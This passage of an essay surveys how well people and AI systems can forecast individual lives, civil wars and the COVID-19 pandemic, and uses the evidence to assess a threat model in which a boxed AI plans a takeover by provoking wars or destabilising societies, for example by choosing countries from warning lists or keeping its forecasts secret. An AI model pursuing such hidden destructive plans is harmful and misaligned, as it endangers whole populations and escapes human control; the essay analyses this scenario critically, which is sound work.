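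Some outcomes were much easier to predict, but mostly because they change slowly. The best models reached 0.53 for household income, and so did the single-variable regression. For the child's height, the best models reached 0.62 and the regression 0.33, but adding one more variable to the regression, the child's relative height at age 9, closed the gap. Measures that combined several questions were somewhat more predictable than single answers, presumably because some of the accidents cancel out. Charles's grades over four years would probably have been easier to predict than his grades in one term.

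Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and have so far analyzed only half of the sample. They did not try newer models that are first trained on many other tables of data. Their results are good evidence against the idea that the contest happened to choose outcomes that were unusually hard to predict, but weaker evidence about what the best current methods could do.

### National registers

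Government registers cover far more people than any survey. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish registers covering about six million people. It treats a life as a text in which each diagnosis, job or change of address is a sentence. After training on records from 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people in a group aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years.

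On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41 at predicting death. A simpler neural network scored 0.37, logistic regression 0.15, and the life tables that insurers use 0.06. Life2vec clearly beat the simple baselines, which shows that some outcomes are easier to predict than those in the contest. But death often follows illness, and the model did better for people with more health records. Emigration, which is more a matter of choice, was harder to predict. The model scored 0.17 and the simpler network 0.14, though scores for events of different rarity are only roughly comparable.

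A Dutch contest is a better test of choices. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the task used population registers, with about four million people in the training data. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data.

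The organisers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the people who had a child and wrongly names few others. The best register model scored 0.59, and a regression on basic facts such as age and existing children scored 0.19. The best survey model scored 0.76, against 0.25 for the same kind of regression. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because several teams adjusted the cutoff for predicting a birth to raise their F1, while the regressions used a fixed 50%.

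A much stronger baseline used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. It scored 0.64, and most of the survey models did not beat it. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. But when the organisers tested the best survey model and the best register model on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors. A small survey that asked about these intentions was more useful than decades of official records on millions of people.

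Small sample size does not explain the error well here either, because beyond about 100,000 people, more register data improved the predictions very little. Part of the remaining error comes from biological chance, since even couples who are trying for a child cannot know when they will conceive. Sivak and colleagues simulated this chance and estimated that a model with perfect information about people's circumstances and wishes would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task. The best model scored well below that range, so better data or methods could still help. However, the simulation left out chance in people's health, jobs and relationships, so the real limit is probably lower.

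### Language models

Researchers can use a language model to simulate a survey respondent by describing a person and asking how that person would answer. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a test in which four models predicted the life satisfaction of individuals in 64 countries. All four did worse than ordinary regression, whose predictions were off by an average of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The models picked up the broad links between satisfaction and factors such as income and health, but were less accurate about individuals. They were small or mid-sized and far weaker than today's best models, so the result does not establish a limit on language models in general.

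Further training on life histories gives mixed results. One team in the Dutch contest trained a language model on people's register records rewritten as ordinary text. That model and another based on life2vec both scored 0.57. The winning model, which used a more conventional method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had more success with a language model they trained on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for logistic regression and 58.2% for a decision-tree method. Its advantage was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event. It was then right 35.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for logistic regression and 15.0% for the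 decision-tree method.

This is probably the strongest sign in these studies that language models can improve individual forecasts. But the overall accuracy covers both real decisions and nearly automatic events, such as military service ending after it has started. When the researchers named a future event and asked the model when it would happen, the model was off by more than four years on average.

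### Plans that depend on particular people

These results are evidence against plans that require a chosen person to do a particular thing years from now, and the boxed-AI story requires several such people in a row. The results are weaker evidence against a planner that works over hours or days. Lundberg and colleagues expect that very short forecasts may be an exception to the general pattern, and an AI in conversation with someone can also ask what they intend to do. The question about intentions was the most useful one in the Dutch contest, but people who answer a fertility survey honestly may still refuse to tell a stranger whether they plan to join a rebellion.

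A planner also needs to predict how people would respond to its actions, which none of these studies tested. They tested predictions of what would happen to people if the forecaster did not intervene, and a model could do well at this without being able to predict the effect of a particular message.

Large groups are easier to predict than individuals. In the Dutch registers, about 15% of people had a child within the three years. If 10,000 people each have a 15% chance, independently of one another, the number who have a child will nearly always be between 1,400 and 1,600, even if nobody can predict which of them will. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' model made many mistakes about individuals, but the lives it generated had about the right spread of ages at marriage, childbirth and death.

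An AI could exploit this by choosing plans that need only some people in a large group to respond, as advertisers do. But the total is predictable only while conditions stay the same. If a recession cut everyone's chance from 15% to 12%, the expected number of parents would fall to 1,200, far below the range that had seemed almost certain. A reliable average is also little help when the outcome depends on one person, such as an officer deciding whether to open fire.

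## Forecasting civil wars: warning systems, expert forecasters and AI forecasters

Civil wars do not average out as births do, because only a few begin each year and each depends on people who watch and react to one another. To start a particular civil war, an AI would need to know which countries were close to one. Governments and aid agencies have long tried to find this out so that they can prevent wars or prepare for them, and their efforts show how well anyone can predict civil wars.

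### How a conflict forecast works

One of the best-known statistical models came in 2010 from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency. It forecast the onset of political instability, including civil wars, genocides and sudden breakdowns of government, two years ahead. It used only four facts about each country: its type of political regime, its infant mortality, whether many of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether its government discriminated against minorities. In a comparison of countries shortly before an onset with countries that stayed stable, the model separated the two groups with a little over 80% accuracy.

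The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, makes more detailed forecasts. It predicts how many people will die each month in fighting that involves a government, both for every country and for squares about 55 km wide across Africa and the Middle East. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts of these deaths. The organisers supplied about 100 variables for each country, with training data going back to 1990. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, which is 3 to 14 months ahead. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, explains that the organisers locked the forecasts until the outcomes were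 known. This prevented teams from adjusting their models to fit events that had already happened.

Each team had to give a range of possible death counts with their probabilities, because countries with the same average can face very different risks. An average of 1.2 deaths a month could mean that one or two people die in most months, or that there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. An aid agency would want to know if a country was in the second situation.

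The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, measures how far the whole range lies from what happened, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a probability q to D deaths and the remaining probability to none, the score is

- q² × D if nobody dies
- (1 − q)² × D if D people die.

A forecast with a 5% chance of 200 deaths therefore scores 0.5 in a quiet month and 180.5 if the 200 deaths occur. A forecast of zero deaths scores 0 and 200 in the same two cases. The cautious forecast's score is worse by 0.5 in each quiet month and better by 19.5 when the deaths occur, so it is the better forecast if their true chance is above 2.5%. This scoring rewards teams for warning about unlikely disasters, but only if they don't warn too often.

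### Continuing wars and new wars

War and peace both tend to continue from one month to the next. In the ViEWS data, 87% of the monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for the small squares are zero. A forecaster can therefore be right most of the time by predicting that next month will be like this one.

To address this, the first ViEWS competition asked for forecasts of *changes* in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Fifteen teams took part, according to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022). On common measures of accuracy, most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change everywhere. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. In November 2020, war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month.

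The no-change forecast has an unfair advantage on some of these measures because nearly all the correct answers are close to zero. Hegre and colleagues still consider complex models with large datasets the best single tool for predicting changes, and a combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. In a plain-language account, *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, the same three organisers, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), wrote that a decade of research had "tremendously increased" the ability to predict that an existing conflict will continue, but that producing useful predictions remained "daunting".

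A forecaster can score very well and still miss every new war. In an invented but realistic example, 30 of 170 countries are at war and 140 are at peace. Each war has a 90% chance of continuing next year, and each peaceful country has a 1% chance of a new war. Forecasting "same as this year" for every country would be right for about 166 of them (27 + 138.6), or 97%, without ever predicting an outbreak. At least two entries in the later ViEWS contest had a similar limitation because they relied on each country's own past death counts.

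Outbreaks are harder to forecast than wars already under way, perhaps because forecasters have less new evidence to use. An ongoing war produces evidence every week, including troop movements and death counts. Before an outbreak, forecasters have mostly slow-moving facts such as poverty, weak government and old grievances, which many countries share for decades without going to war. What finally leads one of these countries to war may happen within days, or in a private conversation that nobody records.

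### Eighteen warnings for one or two wars

A system that predicts most civil wars can still be wrong about most of the countries it flags, because the base rate of civil war (how often one starts) is low.

Take 170 countries, each with a 1% chance of a new civil war in the coming year. On average, 1.7 wars begin. A warning system catches 80% of them and also raises a false alarm for 10% of the countries that stay at peace:

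- wars caught: 0.8 × 1.7 ≈ 1.4
- false alarms: 0.1 × 168.3 ≈ 16.8

The system flags about 18 countries, and one or two of them have a war. A country on the list has a 7.5% chance of war, so anyone who treats the warning as a prediction will be wrong more than nine times in ten. Peaceful countries outnumber countries about to have a war by about 100 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. If the system wrongly flagged 20%, the list would grow to about 35 countries. For half of the warnings to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8%.

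The list is still useful. It raises the estimated risk for 18 countries from 1% to 7.5% and lowers it for the other 152 to about 0.2%. The United Nations could afford to send mediators to all 18, and would miss only about one new war every three years. An AI looking for a society to destabilise could also use the list, but would not learn from it which of the 18 countries was about to go to war or what would trigger a war there.

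### Expert forecasters and how to score them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether people who know a country well can see what the statistics miss. He collected economic and political predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. The specialists in his 2005 book did barely better than random guessing, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better, and named them "superforecasters". His 2015 book with Dan Gardner describes the habits that made them good.

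Subject knowledge may still be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to consider long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

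Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting the month scores 0.09 if it lasts and 0.49 if it fails. If 70% is the true chance, this forecaster can expect an average of 0.21 on such questions. Someone who claims to be 95% sure can expect about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Exaggerated confidence therefore lowers a forecaster's standing even when the more likely outcome usually happens.

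A forecaster's Brier score depends heavily on the questions. For the 170 countries, a forecaster who gives every country the base rate of 1% scores 0.0099. The warning system, with its forecasts of 7.5% and 0.2%, scores 0.0094. Both scores are far better than the score for the ceasefire, and they differ by only about 5%, even though only the warning system distinguishes higher-risk countries from the rest. Different forecasters' scores can be compared only if the questions are the same or equally hard.

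Accuracy also falls as forecasters look further ahead. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock recalled that the accuracy of experts in his earlier study had declined toward chance by about five years out. Some of this decline occurs because small risks accumulate over time. If a president has a 2% chance of losing office each month, the chance of still being in office is 98% after one month, 78% after a year and 50% after about three years. Even if a forecaster knew these odds exactly, their expected Brier score would worsen from 0.02 to 0.17 and then to 0.25. Better information could slow the decline, but forecasters would need to know in advance what would cause the president to lose office.

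### AI forecasters against the best humans

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot, but others who tested it on different questions did not find the same advantage. The evidence since then is much more reliable, because AI systems now make forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. On its scale from 0 to 100, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so the best forecasters of either kind are still far from perfect.

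Half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from questions that a program generates from public data, including counts of violent political events. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. By July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to score higher than the superforecasters on this second half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute considers this significant because these questions often require judgment about one-off events. In October 2025, it had projected that parity would arrive in late 2026.

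There are reasons not to read too much into the tie. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with how superforecasters performed at one point in the past. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term.

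The third reason is that, on market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. If two forecasters do about as well as the price they were shown, a tie between them is weak evidence about how either would do without it.

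Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a more direct comparison. In each round, ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answer some of the same questions as the AI bots, which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the Pros. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did.

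| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a result about as close to a tie as a contest of this size is likely to produce. Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, presumably because the weak ones dragged down the strong ones.

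The company Mantic, whose placings are among the most publicised, advertises that its system came fourth against 539 human forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. On 20 August, with the summer 2026 Cup still running, it was fifth and another bot was first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares such contests to exhibition matches. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck matters a good deal. Mantic's bot came 19th in the spring comparison with the Pros, where Metaculus ranked individuals on 99 questions.

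Few of these questions are about the outbreak of wars. Typical questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for winning a tournament, and the no-change forecast beat most of the models in the first ViEWS competition for the same reason. Equal overall accuracy does not show that AI systems can foresee new wars as well as the best humans, or that either can foresee them well.

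AI systems are much faster and cheaper than human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a forecasting company's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that a project would halve the rate of colds by 2040, citing 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. No one could hire enough people to answer a hundred thousand such questions, so an AI planner could consider far more options than a human team. But the human team can buy the same forecasts, and de Neufville notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. In that sense, the contests already compare AI with humans who have AI tools, and AI is not decisively superhuman by that test.

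De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, has also changed his mind about unwritten knowledge. A year earlier he thought language models could not compete on social and political questions. He now believes that human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut for research that would take too long, whereas an AI can do the research. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Such research weakens the objection that the necessary information is not in any dataset, at least for public events that leave a written record. The objection is stronger for events such as a secret deal between two militia commanders, which leaves much less to read.

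### How much better than humans a forecaster could be

The near-tie could be a brief stage before AI systems pull far ahead, or it could mean that humans and machines are both close to a limit. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that much of the remaining error is irreducible, in the same sense as for the children's grades, and that humans are already near the limit.

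In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits exist and gives weather forecasting as an example. But humans may not be close to those limits, and Sotala concludes that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence.

His discussion of human expertise partly supports this. People become experts by practicing with good feedback, and in some professions experience helps very little because the feedback is poor. A list he reproduces puts weather forecasters among the professions with good performance and intelligence analysts among those with bad performance. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an analyst may wait years to learn whether a government will fall, and by then the situation that led to the forecast has changed. If political forecasters are mediocre because they get so little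 practice, a system that can train on many thousands of past questions might do much better.

An AI would still have few outbreaks of civil war to learn from. At 1.7 a year, thirty years of world history contain about 50, and the causes may have changed during that time. More computing power would not add to that number. An AI could study each case in far greater depth than a human historian, which may help, but it could also find convincing explanations for past wars that do not apply to the next one.

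The tournaments cannot yet settle the disagreement. The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but their gain in the summer was too small to distinguish from chance. If they far outperform the Pros in the next year or two, Kapoor and Narayanan will probably have been wrong about forecasting in general, though they may still be right about unprecedented events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, and it did. An outbreak of war in a long-peaceful country is also a break with the past, so it will probably be among the last things that forecasters learn to predict.

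### From forecasting a war to causing or preventing one

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals. But the forecasting contests, like the studies of individual lives, test only predictions of what will happen if the forecaster does nothing.

Infant mortality helps the Task Force's model predict instability, probably because it is high in poor countries with weak governments. It is useful for forecasting whether or not it causes instability. A vaccination campaign, however, could lower infant mortality without making the government any stronger, and the risk of war might stay the same.

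Sometimes the data even support the opposite of the right conclusion. In this invented example, war has recently ended in 200 countries or regions, half of them fragile and half calmer, and peacekeepers go mostly to the fragile ones.

| | War returns with peacekeepers | War returns without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile places | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Calmer places | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
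| All places | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Peacekeepers reduce the risk in both kinds of place, but war returns more often where they are present because they go where the danger is greatest. A forecaster who knows only whether peacekeepers are present will therefore be more accurate if they predict a higher risk where peacekeepers are present. If a government took this forecast as a reason to withdraw all peacekeepers, the overall rate at which war returns would rise from 21.5% to 30%.

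Separating fragile from calmer places fixes the problem here, but only because someone recorded which places were fragile. Alexander describes a similar approach for AI, in which a system makes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a particular party wins an election. It makes one for every combination of the other relevant facts, then compares cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

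The method also fails if an important fact is missing. A diplomat may send peacekeepers to one valley rather than another because of a conversation with a local commander. If nobody wrote that conversation down, it will not be in any combination of the data.

Researchers usually deal with missing facts by running an experiment in which they assign a treatment at random, so that the treated and untreated groups are alike on average even in ways nobody measured. Doing this with civil wars would be deeply unethical and very slow. If some action doubled a country's yearly risk of war from 1% to 2%, an experiment would need about 2,300 country-years with the action and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 170 countries, that would take 27 years. Researchers can sometimes use chance events in place of random assignment. Economists,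 for example, have used variations in rainfall to study how sudden losses of income affect civil conflict. Researchers may learn something about droughts this way, but little about the effect of a particular rumour.

Acting on forecasts makes it even harder to learn from them. If mediators go to all 18 countries on the warning list and halve the risk there, the expected number of wars in those countries falls from 1.4 to 0.7. The warnings then look less accurate, and because nobody can identify the wars that were prevented, a later analyst may conclude that the system raises too many false alarms.

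History can't be rerun to test what caused a war, so the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, then compare the results with an AI's causal forecasts. This could show whether AI systems can distinguish the causes of a war from what tends to accompany one. It cannot supply the missing facts about a real country, where people have not agreed on a set of rules as players do in a game.

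A planner with destructive aims could try many small provocations in the countries on the list without very precise estimates of their effects, but it would need to know at least whether each one made war more or less likely. A rumour of an attack might lead one side to arm itself, or frighten both sides into talks. An AI can learn much faster about small, frequent outcomes, such as whether a message changes its reader's mind, because it can run thousands of trials in a day. But it would still have to guess whether changing those minds would lead to war.

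## COVID-19: forecasts that change behaviour, and decisions that data did not settle

Civil wars are too rare to give forecasters much practice, but during the COVID-19 pandemic dozens of teams could check their forecasts against new figures every week. Governments also had strong reasons to want good advice, so the pandemic is a fair test of what better reasoning could have changed. However, much depended on chance in its first weeks.

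### Why most introductions died out

In early 2020, each infected person passed the virus on to two or three others on average, yet several countries had imported cases and few or no local ones. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, used the differences in outbreak size between countries to estimate how unevenly people spread the virus. For an average of 2.5 infections per case, they estimated a "dispersion" of about 0.1, where a lower number means that a smaller share of people cause most infections. At that level, roughly 10% of infected people cause 80% of infections, and most infect nobody.

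An outbreak that starts with one person therefore often ends by itself. Let q be the chance of this. The outbreak ends if the first person infects nobody, or if everyone they infect starts a chain that also ends. Each of those chains ends with the same probability q, so two of them both end with probability q², three with probability q³, and so on. Adding up these possibilities, weighted by how likely each number of infections is, gives an equation with q on both sides. With the negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists typically assume, the equation is

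q = (1 + (R/k) × (1 − q))^(−k),

where R is the average number of infections per case and k is the dispersion. For R = 2.5 and k = 0.1, this becomes

q = (1 + 25 × (1 − q))^(−0.1).

*A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) explains how to solve such an equation by putting q = 0 into the right-hand side, then repeatedly putting the answer back in. The first answer, 0.72, is the chance that the first person infects nobody. The next three are 0.81, 0.84 and 0.85, and the answers settle at 0.86. q = 1 also solves the equation, but the smaller solution is the correct one. About 86% of single introductions therefore die out. If everyone were equally infectious and the average were still 2.5, only about 11% would.

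*Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the calculation assumes the population is unlimited, nobody reacts to the epidemic and the virus does not change. These assumptions are reasonable for the first few rounds of infection but not for long after that.

Genetic evidence from Québec is broadly consistent with this pattern. *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that the virus entered the province between 579 and 682 separate times in the first wave. Only 7 to 12 of these introductions led to outbreaks of roughly 1,000 cases or more. This share is much lower than 14%, presumably because public health measures ended many chains of transmission and because 1,000 cases is a high threshold.

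A country cannot rely on this luck for long. If 20 infected travellers arrive independently, the chance that all 20 chains die out is about 5% (0.86²⁰). In early 2020, a forecaster could have been nearly certain that a well-connected country would have an epidemic, even without knowing which traveller would start it or where. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (Althouse, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first explosive outbreaks were in places like Daegu and Qom, although people had expected them in Seoul and Tehran. Daegu might have avoided its outbreak if a remark had made one traveller cancel a trip, but nobody could have known which traveller to talk to.

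Better information would reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Superspreading has causes, such as crowded indoor workplaces and differences in how much virus people carry, and health officials can act on some of them. In a model with an average of three infections per case, Althouse and colleagues found that preventing anyone from infecting more than about ten people would cut the average to 1.09. They also found that growth becomes fairly steady once an outbreak reaches a few dozen cases.

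Even then, chance still affects the size of an epidemic. Penn, Laydon and colleagues studied the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022). Under their pessimistic estimate of how easily the disease spread, the same conditions could have produced an epidemic that died out or one more than six times as large as the real one.

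Epidemiologists still use these methods. After a cruise ship had a cluster of cases of Andes virus, a dangerous hantavirus, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues simulated what would happen if one infected person entered the general population (*Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, 2026). In their main scenario, over 70% of simulated outbreaks died out within four months without any intervention. Promptly isolating more than half of the cases raised the figure above 90%.

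### How far ahead the forecasts worked

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory, began collecting forecasts in April 2020. By May 2022 it had received forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of these models on their forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The models were compared with a naive baseline that forecast no change, with a margin of error based on past changes. Eighteen of them beat the baseline on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. An ensemble that combined all the eligible models did best, with an error 39% lower than the baseline's.

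Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. But the baseline's error nearly doubled between those horizons, so the models were more useful relative to the baseline at four weeks than at one. Two teams regularly made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how much deaths might rise.

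The models were also least accurate when governments most needed them. They tended to predict too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as deaths fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges. Deaths are probably easier to forecast than infections, since many of those who will die in the next few weeks are already ill.

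Extra data did not guarantee accuracy. Three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Today's AI systems might improve on all of these results, but the accuracy of a five-month forecast also depends on new variants, government decisions and how people respond to the forecast.

### When people react to the forecast

Reflexivity occurs when a forecast or policy changes the behaviour it was based on. Cramer and colleagues list it among the difficulties of forecasting a pandemic, but only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change.

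Suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody changes their behaviour, and a published forecast leads people to take precautions that prevent 0.6 deaths for every death it predicts. If the forecast is 1,000 deaths, 400 people will die. Critics may call the forecast alarmist, although the precautions it prompted saved 600 lives. A forecast of 625 deaths would come true, because 1,000 − 0.6 × 625 = 625.

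Accurate forecasting is therefore still possible despite reflexivity, but the forecaster has to know how people will respond. If people are tired of precautions and prevent only 0.3 deaths for every death forecast, the forecast of 625 deaths is followed by about 812.

In some situations, any single forecast will be wrong once it is published, because people act on it. Suppose a government will impose a lockdown only if the forecast is above 500 deaths, and that 200 people will die with a lockdown and 1,000 without one. A forecast above 500 will be followed by 200 deaths, and a forecast of 500 or below will be followed by 1,000, so even a more intelligent forecaster could not publish a correct number. The forecaster can still correctly predict the number of deaths with a lockdown and the number without one, which is also more useful to the government.

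An AI with a secret plan could avoid this problem by keeping its forecasts to itself, but it would still have to predict how people respond to the disease. They become more careful when they hear of full hospitals and relax when cases fall. Penn and colleagues note that behaviour changes, interventions and growing immunity tend to keep the average number of infections per case near one, where chance matters more than during sustained growth. People's reactions therefore make an epidemic harder to predict, even though they help contain it.

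### Social scientists' forecasts of social change

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested how well social scientists could predict changes in American society during the pandemic. It ran two tournaments. In the first, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams made forecasts for the six months from November 2020. Teams could choose among 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. They received more than three years of past data on each.

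The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight line extended from past data, and a "random walk", which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen in the past. The social scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the first tournament, they also did no better than a sample of 802 members of the public on eight measures. Even against the five best entries for each measure, the straight line did better about half the time.

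Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Having published research on the topic helped a little. Confidence did not predict accuracy, though *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) reports that social scientists were at least less confident than the public.

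Errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the last six. Many of the measures moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then began to return to normal, while the teams had mostly started their forecasts from the last pre-pandemic figures. They apparently could not use their theories to predict how people would react to such a shock.

The tournaments have some weaknesses as evidence about a future AI. Some of the measures came from Twitter posts or volunteers on a website, and few social scientists are trained to make forecasts. AI systems that now match the best human forecasters might have done better. But the theories they could learn from the academic literature are largely the same ones the social scientists had, and those theories improved little on extending past trends in a straight line.

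### What better advice could have changed

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI advisers could have helped at almost every stage of the pandemic, and perhaps prevented it.

Before 2020, they would have told governments that spending $100 billion a year on prevention was worthwhile. COVID-19 went on to cost more than $10 trillion. In Wuhan, they would have shown national leaders what was happening and made it safer for local officials to report bad news. In the United States, they would have pushed leaders to overrule the CDC when it blocked other organisations' tests while its own was faulty. They would also have recommended spending perhaps ten times as much on mass-producing vaccines early, and finishing testing months sooner by running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

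Very little of this depends on long-range prediction. Many experts already knew that another pandemic was likely, and Shulman says the people who best understood vaccines were more likely to think developers could deliver them unusually fast. In his account, the main things missing were advice that leaders and the public would believe and enough competent people to carry it out.

Wiblin raised the sceptics' objections with him. Some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments that nobody can run, many people would distrust an AI however good its record was, and politics is partly a struggle for power. Wiblin asked whether the Democrats, who were running against Donald Trump in 2020, would simply have asked their own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine.

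Shulman replied that leaders do not need to convince everyone. They could rely on an AI that their own allies had built or checked, and use it to find and remove delays. A party caught prolonging a pandemic would horrify the public, and AI could help voters work out whom to blame. Even if only 5% of voters switched sides because of the AI's advice, the political effect could be enormous.

This reply is fairly convincing for decisions that a few people can make, such as how much vaccine to order. It is weaker where the people involved have conflicting interests. For example, a local official whose career depends on keeping an outbreak quiet can ask an AI how to hide it rather than how to report it.

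It is weaker still for measures that need millions of people to cooperate. Shulman hopes that an AI built by conservatives could persuade conservatives to accept vaccines. But he acknowledges that people prefer news that supports their side, and that some may want an AI that protects their existing beliefs. He expects AI to improve public understanding on balance, but thinks it will make things either much better or much worse.

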